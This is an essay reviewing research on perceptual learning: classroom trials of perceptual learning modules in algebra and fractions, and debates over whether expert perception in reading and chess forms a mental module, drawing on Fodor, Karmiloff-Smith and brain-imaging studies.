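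The algebra PLM trains something like the skill Yudkowsky wanted from a modality for code, since students have to recognise one equation in two forms. They got better at finding the match, but after 80 minutes they still needed about seven seconds per item and got one in seven wrong. This is not nearly as immediate as recognising a tilted chess pawn, which suggests that the new representation is less native.

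Kellman and colleagues did include a control group in an experiment on fractions, published with the earlier algebra experiments. In one problem, alley cats had caught 5/7 of the mice in a neighbourhood, which came to 70 mice. In another, 5/7 of a school's 70 computer mice were blue. Students had to find the whole in the first problem (98) and a part in the second (50), but many couldn't tell the two problems apart, and some complained that their teacher had set the same question twice.

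All 76 seventh-graders had sixteen lessons on fractions. Two groups then used a perceptual learning module that trained them to tell fraction problems apart. Those groups learned more than the students who had only the lessons, and kept their gains for nine weeks. However, the control group did no extra work on fractions while the others used the module, so the difference may partly reflect extra practice time.

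### Changes in how people take in equations

Faster solving could come from better perception or from something else, such as more confidence about what to do next. In *The Psychophysics of Algebra Expertise* (2014), Bufford, Mettler and colleagues tried to measure perception separately. They briefly showed people two equations side by side and asked only whether the equations were identical. A pair might be 13 + 27 = 5m and 13 = 27 + 5m, which people can compare without knowing any algebra. A similar test could help settle whether radiologists see tissue differently or only interpret it differently.

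Fifty-one undergraduates took this test twice, a day apart. After the first test, about half of them, chosen at random, used the algebra PLM for an average of half an hour. The equations stayed on the screen for one of five durations between 0.2 and 1.6 seconds. The trained students improved reliably more than the others at only one of these durations, just under a second. Nearly all of that advantage came from students who had scored lower on an initial algebra test, and only eleven of those students had used the PLM.

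A modest difference at only one of five durations could easily be due to chance. In a follow-up, Bufford and Kellman gave the control group a different task with the same equations. *Perceptual Learning in Mathematics Produces Durable Encoding Improvements* reports that the PLM group again improved more, so exposure to the equations alone can't explain the gain.

The two experiments are the best evidence that the algebra PLM changes what people take in, rather than just making them quicker at an exercise, but they don't show how. Nearly a second is long enough to look at several places in an equation, so the students may have learned to check the signs and the position of the equals sign first. That would still be perceptual learning in Kellman and Massey's sense, but it is very different from seeing the whole equation at once.

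### A trial in ordinary classrooms

The largest test of PLMs in mathematics was a randomised trial with sixth-graders, mostly in poor urban schools. Massey, Porter and colleagues, in *Efficacy Study of Perceptual Learning Technology in Mathematics Education*, recruited teachers who taught two classes each. They randomly chose one of each teacher's classes to use four PLMs during the year, while the other had its normal lessons. Because each teacher taught both kinds of class, differences in teacher quality couldn't explain the results. The trial ran with two successive cohorts of about a thousand students each.

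The table gives the effects in standard deviations. "None" means that there was no statistically reliable difference between the two kinds of class.

| Test | First cohort | Second cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Length | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Fractions, part 1 | 0.14 | None |
| Fractions, part 2 | None | None |
| Other topics, first unit | None | −0.19 |
| Other topics, second unit | None | None |
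| Combined test one year later | 0.31 | 0.21 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.48 means the average student in a PLM class did better than about 68 per cent of students in the normal classes. For an effect of 0.21, the figure is 58 per cent. Educational software often has smaller effects than these in ordinary schools, and studies rarely find any benefit a year later.

The results for fractions are disappointing by comparison, especially after the earlier experiment. One possible reason is that the PLMs were now meant to replace related activities, so that both groups would spend the same time on mathematics. The negative result for other topics could mean that the PLMs took time from something useful. But it appeared in only one of four comparisons, and surveys of teachers found no difference in the curriculum the two groups covered.

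It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from perceptual learning. In one length exercise, students see where a movement starts and ends, type in the distance, and watch an animation that shows whether they were right. They have to work out an answer as well as recognise a structure. The software also adjusts the practice to each student's speed and accuracy, which could help with any kind of lesson. The trial compared the whole package with normal teaching, and no group used the adaptive software without the perceptual training.

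The researchers built the tests from publicly available questions that matched the content of the PLMs. Such tests tend to show larger effects than general ones. The trial's funder, the US Department of Education's research institute (IES), lists state mathematics tests among the planned measures on its project page, *Perceptual Learning Technology in Mathematics Education*, but the summary by Massey and colleagues doesn't report results from them.

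No full report of the trial appears to have been published. The IES page lists eight publications from the project, including Bufford and colleagues' experiment and a paper on students' conceptual errors, but none gives the trial's complete results. The list may be incomplete. If it isn't, the evidence from about two thousand students is available only as a short summary, without the detail outside researchers would need to check the developers' analysis.

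### Games and visual cues

In the game *From Here to There!*, players drag symbols around the screen to turn one expression into another of equal value. To turn 16 × 29 into (30 − 1) × 4 × 4, for example, a player splits the 16 into 4 × 4 and the 29 into 30 − 1. The game awards more points for using fewer steps, so players benefit from looking at the goal and planning their steps. In a pilot experiment with 475 middle-school students, those who played the game did better on a later test than those who worked through problem sets with hints and feedback.

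*Data from the Efficacy Study of From Here to There!* (Ottmar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes the full trial, which had a more demanding design than the Massey trial in one respect. Every group used educational technology for nine half-hour sessions, so a new program couldn't do better just by being more interesting than an ordinary lesson. One group played *From Here to There!*, and another played DragonBox, a commercial game that starts with pictures of dragons and gradually replaces them with algebraic symbols. The other two groups solved textbook-style problems online, one with hints and feedback as they worked and the other with feedback only afterwards.

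But the trial took place in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic was disrupting schools. The main analysis included only 1,850 of the 4,092 seventh-graders in the data, mostly because the others missed one of the tests. The design also can't isolate the effect of perception, since both games reward players and let them manipulate the symbols as well as look at them.

A more recent experiment by some of the same researchers isolates it better. *Data from the Effects of Congruent and Incongruent Perceptual Cues* (Ottmar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 1,110 sixth-graders practised problems such as 10 + 4 × 8 − 3. For some students, the 4 × 8 was squeezed together or printed in orange. For others, the spacing or colour picked out 10 + 4, which is the wrong place to start. A third version had no cue. Combining the three versions of spacing with the three versions of colour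 gave nine groups. All the students then took the same tests without cues, one straight after practice and another about three weeks later.

Testing without cues is important because a helpful cue might let students answer correctly without knowing the rule. Someone who multiplies first because the 4 and the 8 are touching may not have learned to do so when they aren't. Ottmar and colleagues predicted that helpful cues would improve scores during practice and soon afterwards, but that misleading ones might improve long-term memory, because students would have to think about the rule to get the answer right. In earlier work, they had found that helpful spacing benefited students more if they were already good at spotting equivalent expressions. If that is generally true, cues may be less useful for students who are struggling.

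Both papers describe the experiments and their data, and leave the results to separate articles.

Teachers can also improve the notation instead of training the student. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote that good symbols let people carry out steps of reasoning "almost mechanically by the eye". A good notation gives every reader some of the benefits of a native representation without changing how they perceive, but only as long as it shows the structure that matters.

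### Seeing a step and understanding it

A student can pick option C in the PLM without knowing why it is correct, just by having learned that a term changes sign when it crosses the equals sign. The rule works because subtracting the same amount from both sides gives an equation that is true for exactly the same values of x and y.

For many equations, judging a step by how it looks and by why it is valid gives the same answer, but sometimes it doesn't. Crossing out an x on each side of x² = 5x gives x = 5, which looks as tidy as any step in the PLM. But it loses the solution x = 0, because dividing both sides by x is allowed only when x isn't zero. Students who have learned only what valid steps look like have no reason to check for this unless they also understand why the steps are valid.

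Students can also know the rules of algebra but apply them wrongly or slowly. Landy and Goldstone's students knew that multiplication comes first, but still misread equations that were spaced to mislead them. The algebra students who took 28 seconds over x + 4 = 12 mostly got the right answer, so they knew what to do but were slow. Kellman and colleagues say that PLMs should supplement, not replace, lessons on facts and procedures. Their results support this view. The algebra PLM made students faster at solving equations but not reliably more accurate, which suggests that it mainly gave them fluency with methods they already knew.

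Kellman and Massey wouldn't accept too sharp a division between seeing and understanding, however. They describe a perceptual learning module in which students match graphs, equations and word problems that have the same slope. A rising line doesn't look like a word problem about water heating in a pan, so a student who can match them has learned a relation that isn't tied to either one, which is part of what teachers mean by understanding slope.

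Many students treat the equals sign as an instruction to calculate rather than a statement that two things are equal. Kellman and colleagues suspect this is partly because students nearly always see x on the left and the answer on the right. In their smaller algebra experiment, students took longer to complete the PLM when they had to handle transformations in both directions, although 8 = x − 4 means the same as x − 4 = 8. This fits their explanation, but students who already misunderstood the sign would have had the same difficulty.

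None of these experiments asked students to justify a step, or to reject one that fails only when x is zero. A student who recognises valid steps quickly should have more attention left to ask why they work, but may also feel less need to ask.

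## Whether trained perception amounts to a mental module

A strong chess player can see at a glance that a king is in check without deciding to look for it, and may find the check hard to ignore. People recognise faces and understand their native language in much the same way, and many psychologists attribute those abilities to mental modules. If practice can also build modules, then experts have something close to what Yudkowsky called a modality, a sense with its own brain machinery. In that case, he was too quick to say that Kasparov had only a visual cortex and some very powerful concepts.

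### Fodor's criteria

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the classic account of modules in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He listed nine features and counted a system as modular if it had most of them to a fair degree. Five of these features are easy to test in experts. The examples here are mostly from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009).

- **Speed:** the process takes about half a second or less. People can match a picture to a description with 96 per cent accuracy after seeing it for 167 milliseconds.
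- **Automatic operation:** the right input starts the process, and the person can't stop it. English speakers can't hear English as mere noise.
- **Independence from belief:** the process can't use what the person knows elsewhere. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with different arrowheads look unequal, even to somebody who has just measured them.
- **Restricted domain:** the process handles one kind of input, such as faces or colours.
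- **Fixed neural basis:** the process has its own brain circuitry, so damage can remove one ability and spare others. Some patients can no longer recognise faces but still recognise objects.

Fodor treated independence from a person's beliefs as more or less essential to a module. A module can still contain its own information, just as a mechanism for understanding English must contain English grammar. A chess module could therefore contain tens of thousands of patterns, as long as it couldn't use the player's other beliefs, such as a suspicion that the opponent has set a trap.

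Fodor also expected a module's output to be fairly simple, so it might identify a dog or a chair, but not a proton. By that standard, a chess module could identify that a rook attacks the king, but not that White should sacrifice a bishop. Fodor thought that reasoning and deciding could never be modular, because almost anything a person knows might be relevant. This seems true of choosing a chess move, since a player may consider the clock, the opponent's habits and the tournament standings. If there is a chess module, it must be part of how players see the position rather than how they choose a move.

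Innateness, one of the features on Fodor's list, seems to rule out trained modules. He thought that experience triggers a module's development in much the same way in every child, so on a strict reading, nobody can acquire one by studying chess or X-rays.

### Modules that form through development

The British developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith rejected Fodor's claim that modules are innate. In *Beyond Modularity* (1992), she proposed that infants start with slight biases, such as a tendency to look at faces, and that parts of the brain gradually specialise as they process more of the same input. On her account, any modules adults have are the result of development.

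Some of Karmiloff-Smith's best evidence came from Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that causes learning difficulties. Many people with the syndrome score in the normal range on face recognition tests, but she and her colleagues found that they rely more than other people do on separate features and less on how the features fit together. Their ability had developed differently, although the normal scores had looked like proof that an innate face module had survived intact.

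Karmiloff-Smith also thought that people can go beyond automatic skill, and gave the example of learning the piano. A beginner plays a piece note by note. With practice, the player performs it as a single unit and has to go back to the start after a stumble. A more advanced pianist can start anywhere, vary the piece or borrow a phrase from it. If other kinds of expertise develop like this, moderately skilled performers may be the most module-like, and the best experts may have regained some control.

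If modules can form in this way, experiments can test whether practice builds them. Fodor's other criteria still apply, but a system can then meet them to varying degrees.

### Perception, attention or judgement

The claim that practice builds a module is stronger than the claim that practice changes what people see. An expert might see differently but still be able to alter what they see by thinking about it. Practice might also leave perception unchanged and only teach experts where to attend or how to judge what everyone sees.

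Psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl set a high standard for showing that perception has changed. In *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016), they counted more than 175 papers since 1995 claiming that beliefs, desires or other mental states alter what people see. They argue that none of this research is convincing, because it mistakes effects on judgement, memory or attention for effects on vision.

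In one experiment that they criticise, people who had thought about an unethical act rated the room as darker, using a numerical scale. Firestone and Scholl repeated it with a scale made of grey patches. If the whole world looked darker to these people, the patches should have looked darker too, and the effect should have cancelled out. But they still chose darker patches, so the room can't really have looked darker to them. (Art historians once made a similar mistake by suggesting that El Greco painted elongated figures because an eye defect stretched everything he saw. It would have stretched his canvas too.)

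Much of the research on experts is open to similar criticism, because rating a mammogram takes judgement, rebuilding a chess position takes memory, and comparing colours in an equation may depend on attention.

Firestone and Scholl accept, however, that experience can make the visual system more sensitive to shapes it has often encountered. When an image could show either of two shapes against a background, people tend to see the familiar one, such as a woman's profile, as the object. Turning the image upside down removes the effect, even if people know what the upside-down shape is. Firestone and Scholl conclude that the effect comes from greater sensitivity to certain contours, not from knowledge about women.

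Chess masters recall positions less well when the board is reflected left to right. They surely know that a mirrored attack is still an attack, so knowledge of chess can't fully replace familiarity with particular arrangements. However, a memory test can't show that their vision has changed.

#### Connolly and Stokes

The philosopher Kevin Connolly defends the view that trained perception really is perception. A summary of his 2019 book on the subject describes its evidence as coming from psychology and neuroscience. But he is cautious about what experts see. When wrens come to look different to someone who has learned to recognise them, some philosophers conclude that the birdwatcher literally sees the property of being a wren. Connolly's *Perceptual Learning and the Contents of Perception* offers a simpler explanation, that the birdwatcher's attention has moved to other visible properties,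 perhaps tail shape or wing markings, and this changes how the bird looks.

Connolly and the sceptics therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both accept that attention changes, but Connolly counts a lasting change as perceptual learning, while Firestone and Scholl treat attention as a special case. Discover's *Cognition and Perception Are Separate After All* calls attention a "chink in the armor" of their perceptual module, because people can direct it deliberately. But trained attention isn't always under deliberate control. In the experiment Goldstone cites, people who had practised searching for certain letters couldn't stop noticing them.

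According to what Connolly calls the offloading view, perceptual learning shifts work from deliberate thought to perception, which frees the mind for other things. In *What Is Perceptual Learning?* on The Brains Blog, he gives the example of a professional surfer, who doesn't have to think about the basics when picking a wave. This view is close to Kellman and Massey's account of fluency, and it fits the case of the airline pilots who read their instruments and still remembered to call out their distance from the runway. Jenkin explains in *The Function of Perceptual Learning* (2023) that offloading makes perceptual learning mainly a tool for thought, even though the learning happens in perception.

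The offloading view explains less well how radiologists detect the gist of a mammogram. Before training, people can't detect it even with unlimited time, so there is no slow, deliberate version of the task for perception to take over. Radiologists seem to have gained a new ability rather than automated an old one.

Another philosopher, Dustin Stokes, uses experts to argue against modules. In *Précis of Thinking and Perceiving*, he claims that experts' perceptual experience differs from novices', and that it differs because of what experts have learned to think about. In a simple case, Waldo's red and white stripes automatically stand out to people who are looking for him and know what he looks like. Stokes argues that exposure alone is often not enough to produce expertise, and that experts need training rich in concepts.

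The evidence on the role of concepts is mixed. The success of brief written instructions in chick sexing supports Stokes's view. But radiographers matched doctors at detecting the gist of early mammograms, and some novices learned to do it from feedback alone. Concepts seem to help most when someone has described the feature that matters.

Even if Stokes is right about training, experts could still have modules. Fodor distinguished the influence of experience and training over time from the influence of a belief at the moment of looking. A medical student might need anatomy lectures to learn to see a shadow on an X-ray, and years later be unable to stop seeing it, whatever they think about the patient. To test whether expert perception is modular, researchers have to change what experts currently believe or want and see whether their perception changes too.

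### Reading

Reading is the best candidate for a trained module, and most adults have practiced it for decades. It is also fast, taking less than a quarter of a second per word at an ordinary 250 words a minute. When the psychologist Keith Rayner and his colleagues made each word vanish about 60 milliseconds after the reader's eyes landed on it, people still read at almost their normal speed.

The American psychologist John Ridley Stroop showed in 1935 that reading is also hard to stop. He asked students to name the ink colours of a hundred colour words, each printed in the wrong colour, such as "red" in green ink. They took about 110 seconds, compared with 63 seconds for a hundred coloured squares, even though they knew the words were irrelevant. When they read the words instead, the wrong colours slowed them by only about two seconds.

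Children show this interference only once they start learning to read, so practice must cause it. In 1988 Colin MacLeod and Kevin Dunbar produced something similar in adults by teaching them to call unfamiliar shapes by colour names. At first, the colour a shape was printed in interfered with naming the shape, but the shape's name didn't interfere with naming the colour. After twenty days of practice, it was the other way round. Automatic operation evidently develops gradually, as we would expect from Karmiloff-Smith's account.

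Belief can affect reading more than it affects the Müller-Lyer illusion. Colouring one letter of each word, instead of the whole word, can greatly reduce Stroop interference. In 2002 Amir Raz and his colleagues told highly suggestible people under hypnosis that they would later see meaningless symbols from a foreign language, and the participants' Stroop interference almost disappeared. It is unclear whether they stopped reading the words or stopped attending to them, but people can't undo the Müller-Lyer illusion in this way.

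Context also affects perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an experiment in which a noise replaces the first sound of a spoken word ending in "-eel". Listeners hear "wheel" if the sentence goes on to mention an axle, and "peel" if it mentions an orange. A language module with its own dictionary could restore a missing sound when only one word fits, but it couldn't choose between "wheel" and "peel" without some information about axles and oranges. Readers use context too, and spend less time on words they can predict. So beliefs can probably influence reading, but not easily.

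Trained perception is certainly restricted in its domain. Someone who reads only English isn't slowed down by the meaning of Chinese colour words when naming the ink colour they are printed in, because to them the characters are just shapes.

#### The visual word form area

Reading also has a fairly fixed place in the brain. A small region on the underside of the left hemisphere, which neuroscientists call the visual word form area, responds strongly to written words. It is in nearly the same place in readers of English, Hebrew and Chinese. Damage in or near it can remove the ability to read while leaving speech and writing almost intact. In 1892, the French neurologist Jules Dejerine described a patient who could write a sentence but couldn't read it back.

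People have been writing for only about 5,000 years, and until recently most of them couldn't read, so evolution can't have produced a brain region for reading. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and the neurologist Laurent Cohen proposed that learning to read takes over circuits that evolved for recognising objects and faces, a process they call neuronal recycling. On their account, the reading region is in the same place in everyone because that part of the brain already processes fine visual detail and has connections to the language areas.

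The hypothesis also explains why children who are learning to read often confuse "b" and "d" or write letters backwards. The old circuits for object recognition largely ignore the difference between left and right, because it is useful to recognise a cup whichever way its handle points. Children have to unlearn this when they learn to read.

In 2010 Dehaene and his colleagues compared 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal. Thirty-one had learned to read as children, 22 had learned as adults, and ten couldn't read. The better people read, the more strongly the visual word form area responded to words, including among those who had learned as adults. The area also responded slightly less to faces in readers, possibly because words and faces compete for space there. The study didn't follow anyone through training, but it is hard to see what besides learning to read could produce a strong response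 to writing.

The region also becomes active when people name pictures, as Cathy Price and Joseph Devlin pointed out in 2003, so it isn't devoted entirely to reading. People blind from birth use it to read Braille, which suggests that its role isn't purely visual. It is a better example of a skill having a fixed location in the brain than of circuitry dedicated to one skill.

### Chess under the same criteria

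Experts perform some chess tasks fast enough to meet Fodor's speed criterion for modules, such as taking in most of a quarter-board in 150 milliseconds. In *It Takes Two*, Bilalić and colleagues also tracked players' eyes and found that novices looked directly at the pieces more often than experts, who could identify them with peripheral vision. Judging a whole position takes longer, and even de Groot's grandmasters had a few seconds to look at the board.

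Chess perception is also partly automatic. When experts had to decide whether a red piece was giving check, they couldn't ignore a second piece that was giving check, an effect very similar to Stroop interference. Amy Boggan, James Bartlett and Daniel Krawczyk found in 2012 that experts have trouble judging one half of a board without being influenced by the other, as most people do with faces. According to Neuroscience News' *Chess Experts Help Researchers Understand How We See the World*, the researchers hoped to develop training that would produce this kind of whole-image perception in other fields.

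#### Einstellung

Experts sometimes fail to see a better solution once they have found a familiar one. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate and asked them to find the quickest. One took five moves and used the smothered mate, a well-known sequence in which a knight mates a king trapped by its own pieces. The other was less familiar but took only three. According to Scientific American's *How Psychologists Study the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, players who had spotted the smothered mate seemed unable to see the three-move solution. When the researchers moved a bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked, players found it.

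In *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) report that chess players who had already found one solution kept looking at the squares that mattered for it. The players said they were looking for a better solution, and they probably believed it. This looks like perception that doesn't respond to what the person wants.

In *Inflexibility of Experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet found that a familiar solution reduced chess experts to the level of players about three standard deviations (some 600 Elo points) weaker. But the stronger the experts were, the less it affected them. If perception simply became more modular with practice, it should have affected the strongest players most. The result fits Karmiloff-Smith's pianist better, since the best players had kept or regained some control over what they had learned.

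Einstellung is weak evidence for a module because it can develop within minutes, without years of practice. Bilalić and McLeod (2014), in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, trace the research back to the psychologist Abraham Luchins, who in 1942 asked people to measure out water with imaginary jugs. With jugs of 21, 127 and 3 units, you can get 100 by filling the largest, then pouring off 21 once and 3 twice. After several problems with this solution, people kept using it when a simpler one would do. Given jugs of 23, 49 and 3 units and asked for 20, many worked out 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 instead of 23 − 3.

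Players can also escape the effect. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) changed the problem so that the familiar move was a blunder. All the experts avoided it, and their eyes gradually moved away from that part of the board because they had calculated that the move was bad. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, by contrast, the lines still look unequal to people who have measured them.

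A better test of independence from belief would use the check-detection task with new rules. Researchers could tell experts that bishops move like rooks for the next hour. If a bishop diagonal to the king still slowed experts' answers that the king was not in check, they would be seeing an attack they knew didn't exist. I expect this would happen at least for a while, but it would be important to know how soon the effect wore off.

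### Chess and the face area

The debate over whether chess has a fixed neural basis has focused on the fusiform face area, a region on the underside of the brain that responds strongly to faces. Some researchers believe it is a module for faces. Others think it serves visual expertise in general, because it also responds when car enthusiasts look at cars or birdwatchers look at birds. Those results could be explained by cars and birds having something like a face at the front, but that explanation wouldn't apply to chess positions.

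Bilalić (2013), in *Fusiform Face Area in Chess Expertise*, summarises an earlier experiment in which the fusiform face area responded more to chess positions in experts than in novices. This happened even when the players were only counting pieces, which suggests that the response was automatic. He then scanned twelve experts and fourteen novices while they looked at faces, single pieces and whole positions. The area again responded more to positions in experts, though the difference was only just statistically significant. Its response to single pieces did not differ between the groups. In another experiment, eight experts and eight novices judged whether one piece was giving check to another, and the area responded about equally in both groups.

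The check result complicates attempts to connect the face area with expert perception. Seeing a check is the chess ability with the best behavioural evidence for fast, automatic and parallel processing, yet the face area doesn't seem to explain it. Bilalić acknowledges that the experiment may have been too small to find a difference.

In 2011, Krawczyk, Boggan and colleagues reported the opposite result for whole positions. They scanned six experts and six novices, all men, and found that their face areas didn't respond more strongly to chess positions than to other images. Other areas of the experts' brains did respond differently to real and random positions. Boggan and Krawczyk also worked on the experiment in which experts took in the whole board at once, so they accept that experts process chess positions a bit like faces, but they doubt that the same brain region does both.

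With six people in each group, Krawczyk and colleagues could easily have missed a small effect. They also asked whether the area responds more to chess than to other things, whereas Bilalić asked whether it responds more to chess in experts than in novices. Faces produced by far the strongest response in Bilalić's experiment, so the area could respond a little more to chess in experts and still respond more to other things. *Revisiting the Role of the Fusiform Face Area in Expertise* (Bilalić, 2016) used more sensitive methods and found that the pattern of activity in the area also distinguished chess stimuli better in experts.

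Bilalić probably has the better case that chess expertise affects the face area. But that wouldn't make the area a chess module, because it would still respond mainly to faces. The case for calling the visual word form area a reading module is much stronger.

### Other differences in chess players' brains

In *Neural correlates of chess expertise*, Williams, Palace and colleagues (2025) reviewed 18 brain-imaging studies from 2014 to 2024. They conclude that experts show more activity in the fusiform gyrus, which contains the face area, and in part of the temporal lobe, along with stronger connections in networks for control and decisions. Both of the original 2011 papers were too old to be included, so the review's evidence on the face area depends heavily on Bilalić's 2016 paper and doesn't settle the dispute.

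At least eight of the 18 studies compared experts with novices using anatomical images or recordings of the brain at rest, with no chess task in the scanner. The differences they found are spread across the brain, and some connections are stronger in experts while others are weaker. *A Brain Imaging Study on the Association Between Chess Expertise* (2026) also found differences at rest in the frontal, limbic and visual regions of schoolchildren who play chess. These results don't look like one specialised mechanism, though scans at rest would be a poor way to find one.

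Differences in anatomy are also hard to interpret. *Cortical thickness and functional connectivity changes in Chinese chess experts* (Ouellette, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) compared 29 experts with 29 novices and found ten regions where the experts' cortex was thinner and none where it was thicker. Thickness had no significant relation to rating, years of experience or hours of practice. If training had thinned the cortex, we might expect those who trained most to have the thinnest. The experts had started at about age eight on average, so early training could have affected how their brains matured. But children with different brains may also be more likely to take up chess.

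In *The Double Take of Expertise*, Bilalić proposes that experts recruit additional brain areas, which let them use their knowledge. This contrasts with the popular idea that practice makes the brain more efficient, so it has less work to do. In an experiment reported in *The temporo-parietal junction contributes to global gestalt perception*, an area on the right side of the brain that helps people see a whole from its parts was more active in experts when they looked at chess positions, but not when they looked at faces.

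### What the expert brain distinguishes

We can't tell what information a brain region carries from increased activity alone. To investigate that information, Costantino, Bilalić and Op de Beeck (2025, *Lower-Dimensional, Optimized Representations of High-Level Information in Chess Experts*) scanned 20 chess experts, all rated at least 1800, and 20 novices who knew the rules and could recognise checkmate. Everyone saw the same 40 boards and judged whether each was more favourable than the one before.

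Half the boards contained a forced checkmate. Each had a partner that was identical except for one pawn, which prevented the mate and so gave the board a very different meaning to a chess player. The boards also varied in strategy, such as whether the mate involved a queen and rook or a knight and bishop.

The researchers used representational similarity analysis. For each brain region, they measured how much activity patterns differed between the boards in each of the 780 possible pairs. They compared these differences with what they would expect if the region responded to a particular property of the boards. If it responded to checkmate, any two mating positions should produce similar patterns, and a mating position and its near-identical partner should produce different ones. If it responded to appearance, the partners should produce similar patterns.

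The brain activity of experts and novices reflected visual similarity about equally. Checkmate and strategy influenced the experts' activity patterns more strongly, in some visual areas but also in parietal and frontal areas involved in memory, planning and control. We would expect this if experts and novices start with much the same visual information and experts extract more of the relevant relations from it.

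This doesn't show that the experts perceived those relations directly. They had to evaluate every board, and they presumably worked out more of the checkmates than the novices did. Their brains may have distinguished the boards partly because they knew the answers. Scanners are too slow to separate a relation that a player sees in a fifth of a second from a conclusion reached two seconds later.

Costantino and colleagues also estimated how many independent dimensions the activity in each region used. Imagine describing 40 wines. If sweet wines are always fruity and dry ones never are, a single scale covers both qualities. If sweetness and fruitiness vary separately, you need two. The researchers measured this with the participation ratio:

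participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

Each λ is the amount of variation along one independent dimension, and 40 boards give at most 39 dimensions. The ratio ranges from 1, when all the variation is along one dimension, to 39, when it is spread equally across all 39. If two dimensions carry 80 and 20 per cent of the variation, the ratio is 1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04), or about 1.5.

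Experts had lower ratios than novices in most regions. Costantino and colleagues interpret this as compression and connect it with chunks and templates, which also let players represent a position with fewer units. But random noise spreads variation over many dimensions, so the experts' ratios could be lower partly because their brains responded more consistently. Fewer dimensions also don't always indicate better learning. In *Effective learning is accompanied by high dimensional and efficient representations* (2021), people who learned the values of unfamiliar objects quickly had higher-dimensional brain activity than slow learners. Both results may be right, since that experiment covered early learning and chess experts have had years to discard irrelevant distinctions.

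A fuller account of the chess research, *Low-Dimensional and Optimised Representations of High-Level Information in the Expert Brain*, adds that experts rely less on sensory areas and more on frontoparietal networks, which people use for many kinds of difficult tasks. A chess module should produce nearly the opposite pattern. The finding is also a problem for the offloading view, on which practice should move work from general-purpose thinking to perception. The task may explain some of the shift, because comparing two positions requires thought and experts have more to think about. Having players only watch for a change of colour would test whether the shift remains when they have no reason to evaluate the boards.

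### Which criteria trained perception meets

| Criterion | Reading | Chess |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Met | Met for simple relations such as check, but not for judging a whole position |
| Automatic operation | Mostly met | Met for simple relations |
| Independence from belief | Partly met | Not shown, and calculation can redirect experts' attention |
| Restricted domain | Met | Met |
| Fixed neural basis | Mostly met, though the region has other uses | Not met on present evidence |

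Reading comes close enough to count as a module if we accept Karmiloff-Smith's view that modules can form through learning. Chess as a whole does not, though it seems to contain some small module-like skills, such as detecting a check, within a much larger ability that depends on general memory and thought. Radiologists' perception of a mammogram's gist is fast and specific to its domain, but researchers haven't tested whether radiologists can suppress it or whether it has its own area in the brain.

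A looser definition of a module would change the conclusion about chess. The philosopher Peter Carruthers does not require a module to be fast or independent of belief, and the psychologists Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban count any functionally specialised mechanism as a module. Chess perception would probably qualify under Barrett and Kurzban's definition, but so might touch-typing or parallel parking. Calling it a module would then mean only that practice had made it specialised, which nobody disputes.

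## What limits the perception people can acquire

Experts still miss a great deal. Airline pilots overlook frozen instruments, and radiologists who look for the earliest traces of a cancer do little better than guessing. These experts may need more time or better feedback, or they may have started too late in life. The human brain may also be unable to build the representation they need, whatever training it gets. Only this last possibility would be an acquisition limit in the strict sense, a bound on what people can learn rather than on how fast they learn it.

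### Time

Chess theory allows a rough calculation of how long it should take to become a master. Gobet and Simon put the time needed to store a new chunk in long-term memory at about eight seconds. If a master knows 50,000 chunks, the usual rough estimate, storing them all should take

50,000 × 8 seconds = 400,000 seconds, or about 111 hours.

That is less than three weeks of full-time work. Even 300,000 chunks, the number in one version of the CHREST program, would take only 667 hours. Real players need far longer. Gobet and Campitelli (2007), in *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*, surveyed 104 Argentine players and found that the fastest needed just over 3,000 hours of practice to reach master level, and the slowest more than 23,000. If each knew 50,000 chunks, the fastest learned a chunk about every three and a half minutes, and the slowest took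 about 28 minutes per chunk.

The eight-second figure comes from experiments in which people memorised verbal material, so it might not apply to chess. Gobet and Simon, in *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, checked it by showing positions to twenty players for between one second and a minute. They summarised the results with the formula

P = 100 − B × e^(−c(t − 1))

P is the percentage of pieces a player puts back correctly, and t is the viewing time in seconds. B is the percentage still missing after one second, and c measures how quickly the player picks up the rest.

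| Players | Real positions: recall after 1 second | Real positions: c | Random positions: recall after 1 second | Random positions: c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 71% | 0.435 | 19% | 0.018 |
| Experts | 34% | 0.074 | 15% | 0.012 |
| Class A | 25% | 0.033 | 9% | 0.006 |

By this formula, a class A player needs about thirty seconds to recall as much of a real position as a master does after one second. But the master needs about a minute to recall that much of a random board. Masters recognise familiar patterns almost at once but learn unfamiliar ones slowly, as expected if storing a chunk takes several seconds. CHREST, which took eight seconds to learn a new chunk and two to add to an old one, produced similar results. The experiment tested memory only moments later, though, and a player may have forgotten the pattern by the following week.

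Forgetting is one reason mastery takes so much longer than 111 hours. Another is that a four-hour game may contain only a handful of useful new patterns, and the player has to work out which they are. Players also have to learn which moves go with each pattern, and to practise calculating. Nobody has measured how the hours divide among these tasks, but the 111-hour estimate suggests that very little of the time goes on storage. A teacher who chose the patterns and gave quick answers might therefore save players a lot of time, as PLMs seem to do for instrument panels, though no one appears to have produced a chess master this way.

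### Deliberate practice

The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued that how people practice matters as much as how long they practice. According to Ericsson (2006), people who carry out routine work competently may stop improving, and to improve further they have to deliberately change particular parts of their performance. The original model for this "deliberate practice" was the music lesson, in which a teacher gives a violinist a goal for the week and an exercise for reaching it. The student plays a passage, hears how it differs from the intended sound, and tries again.

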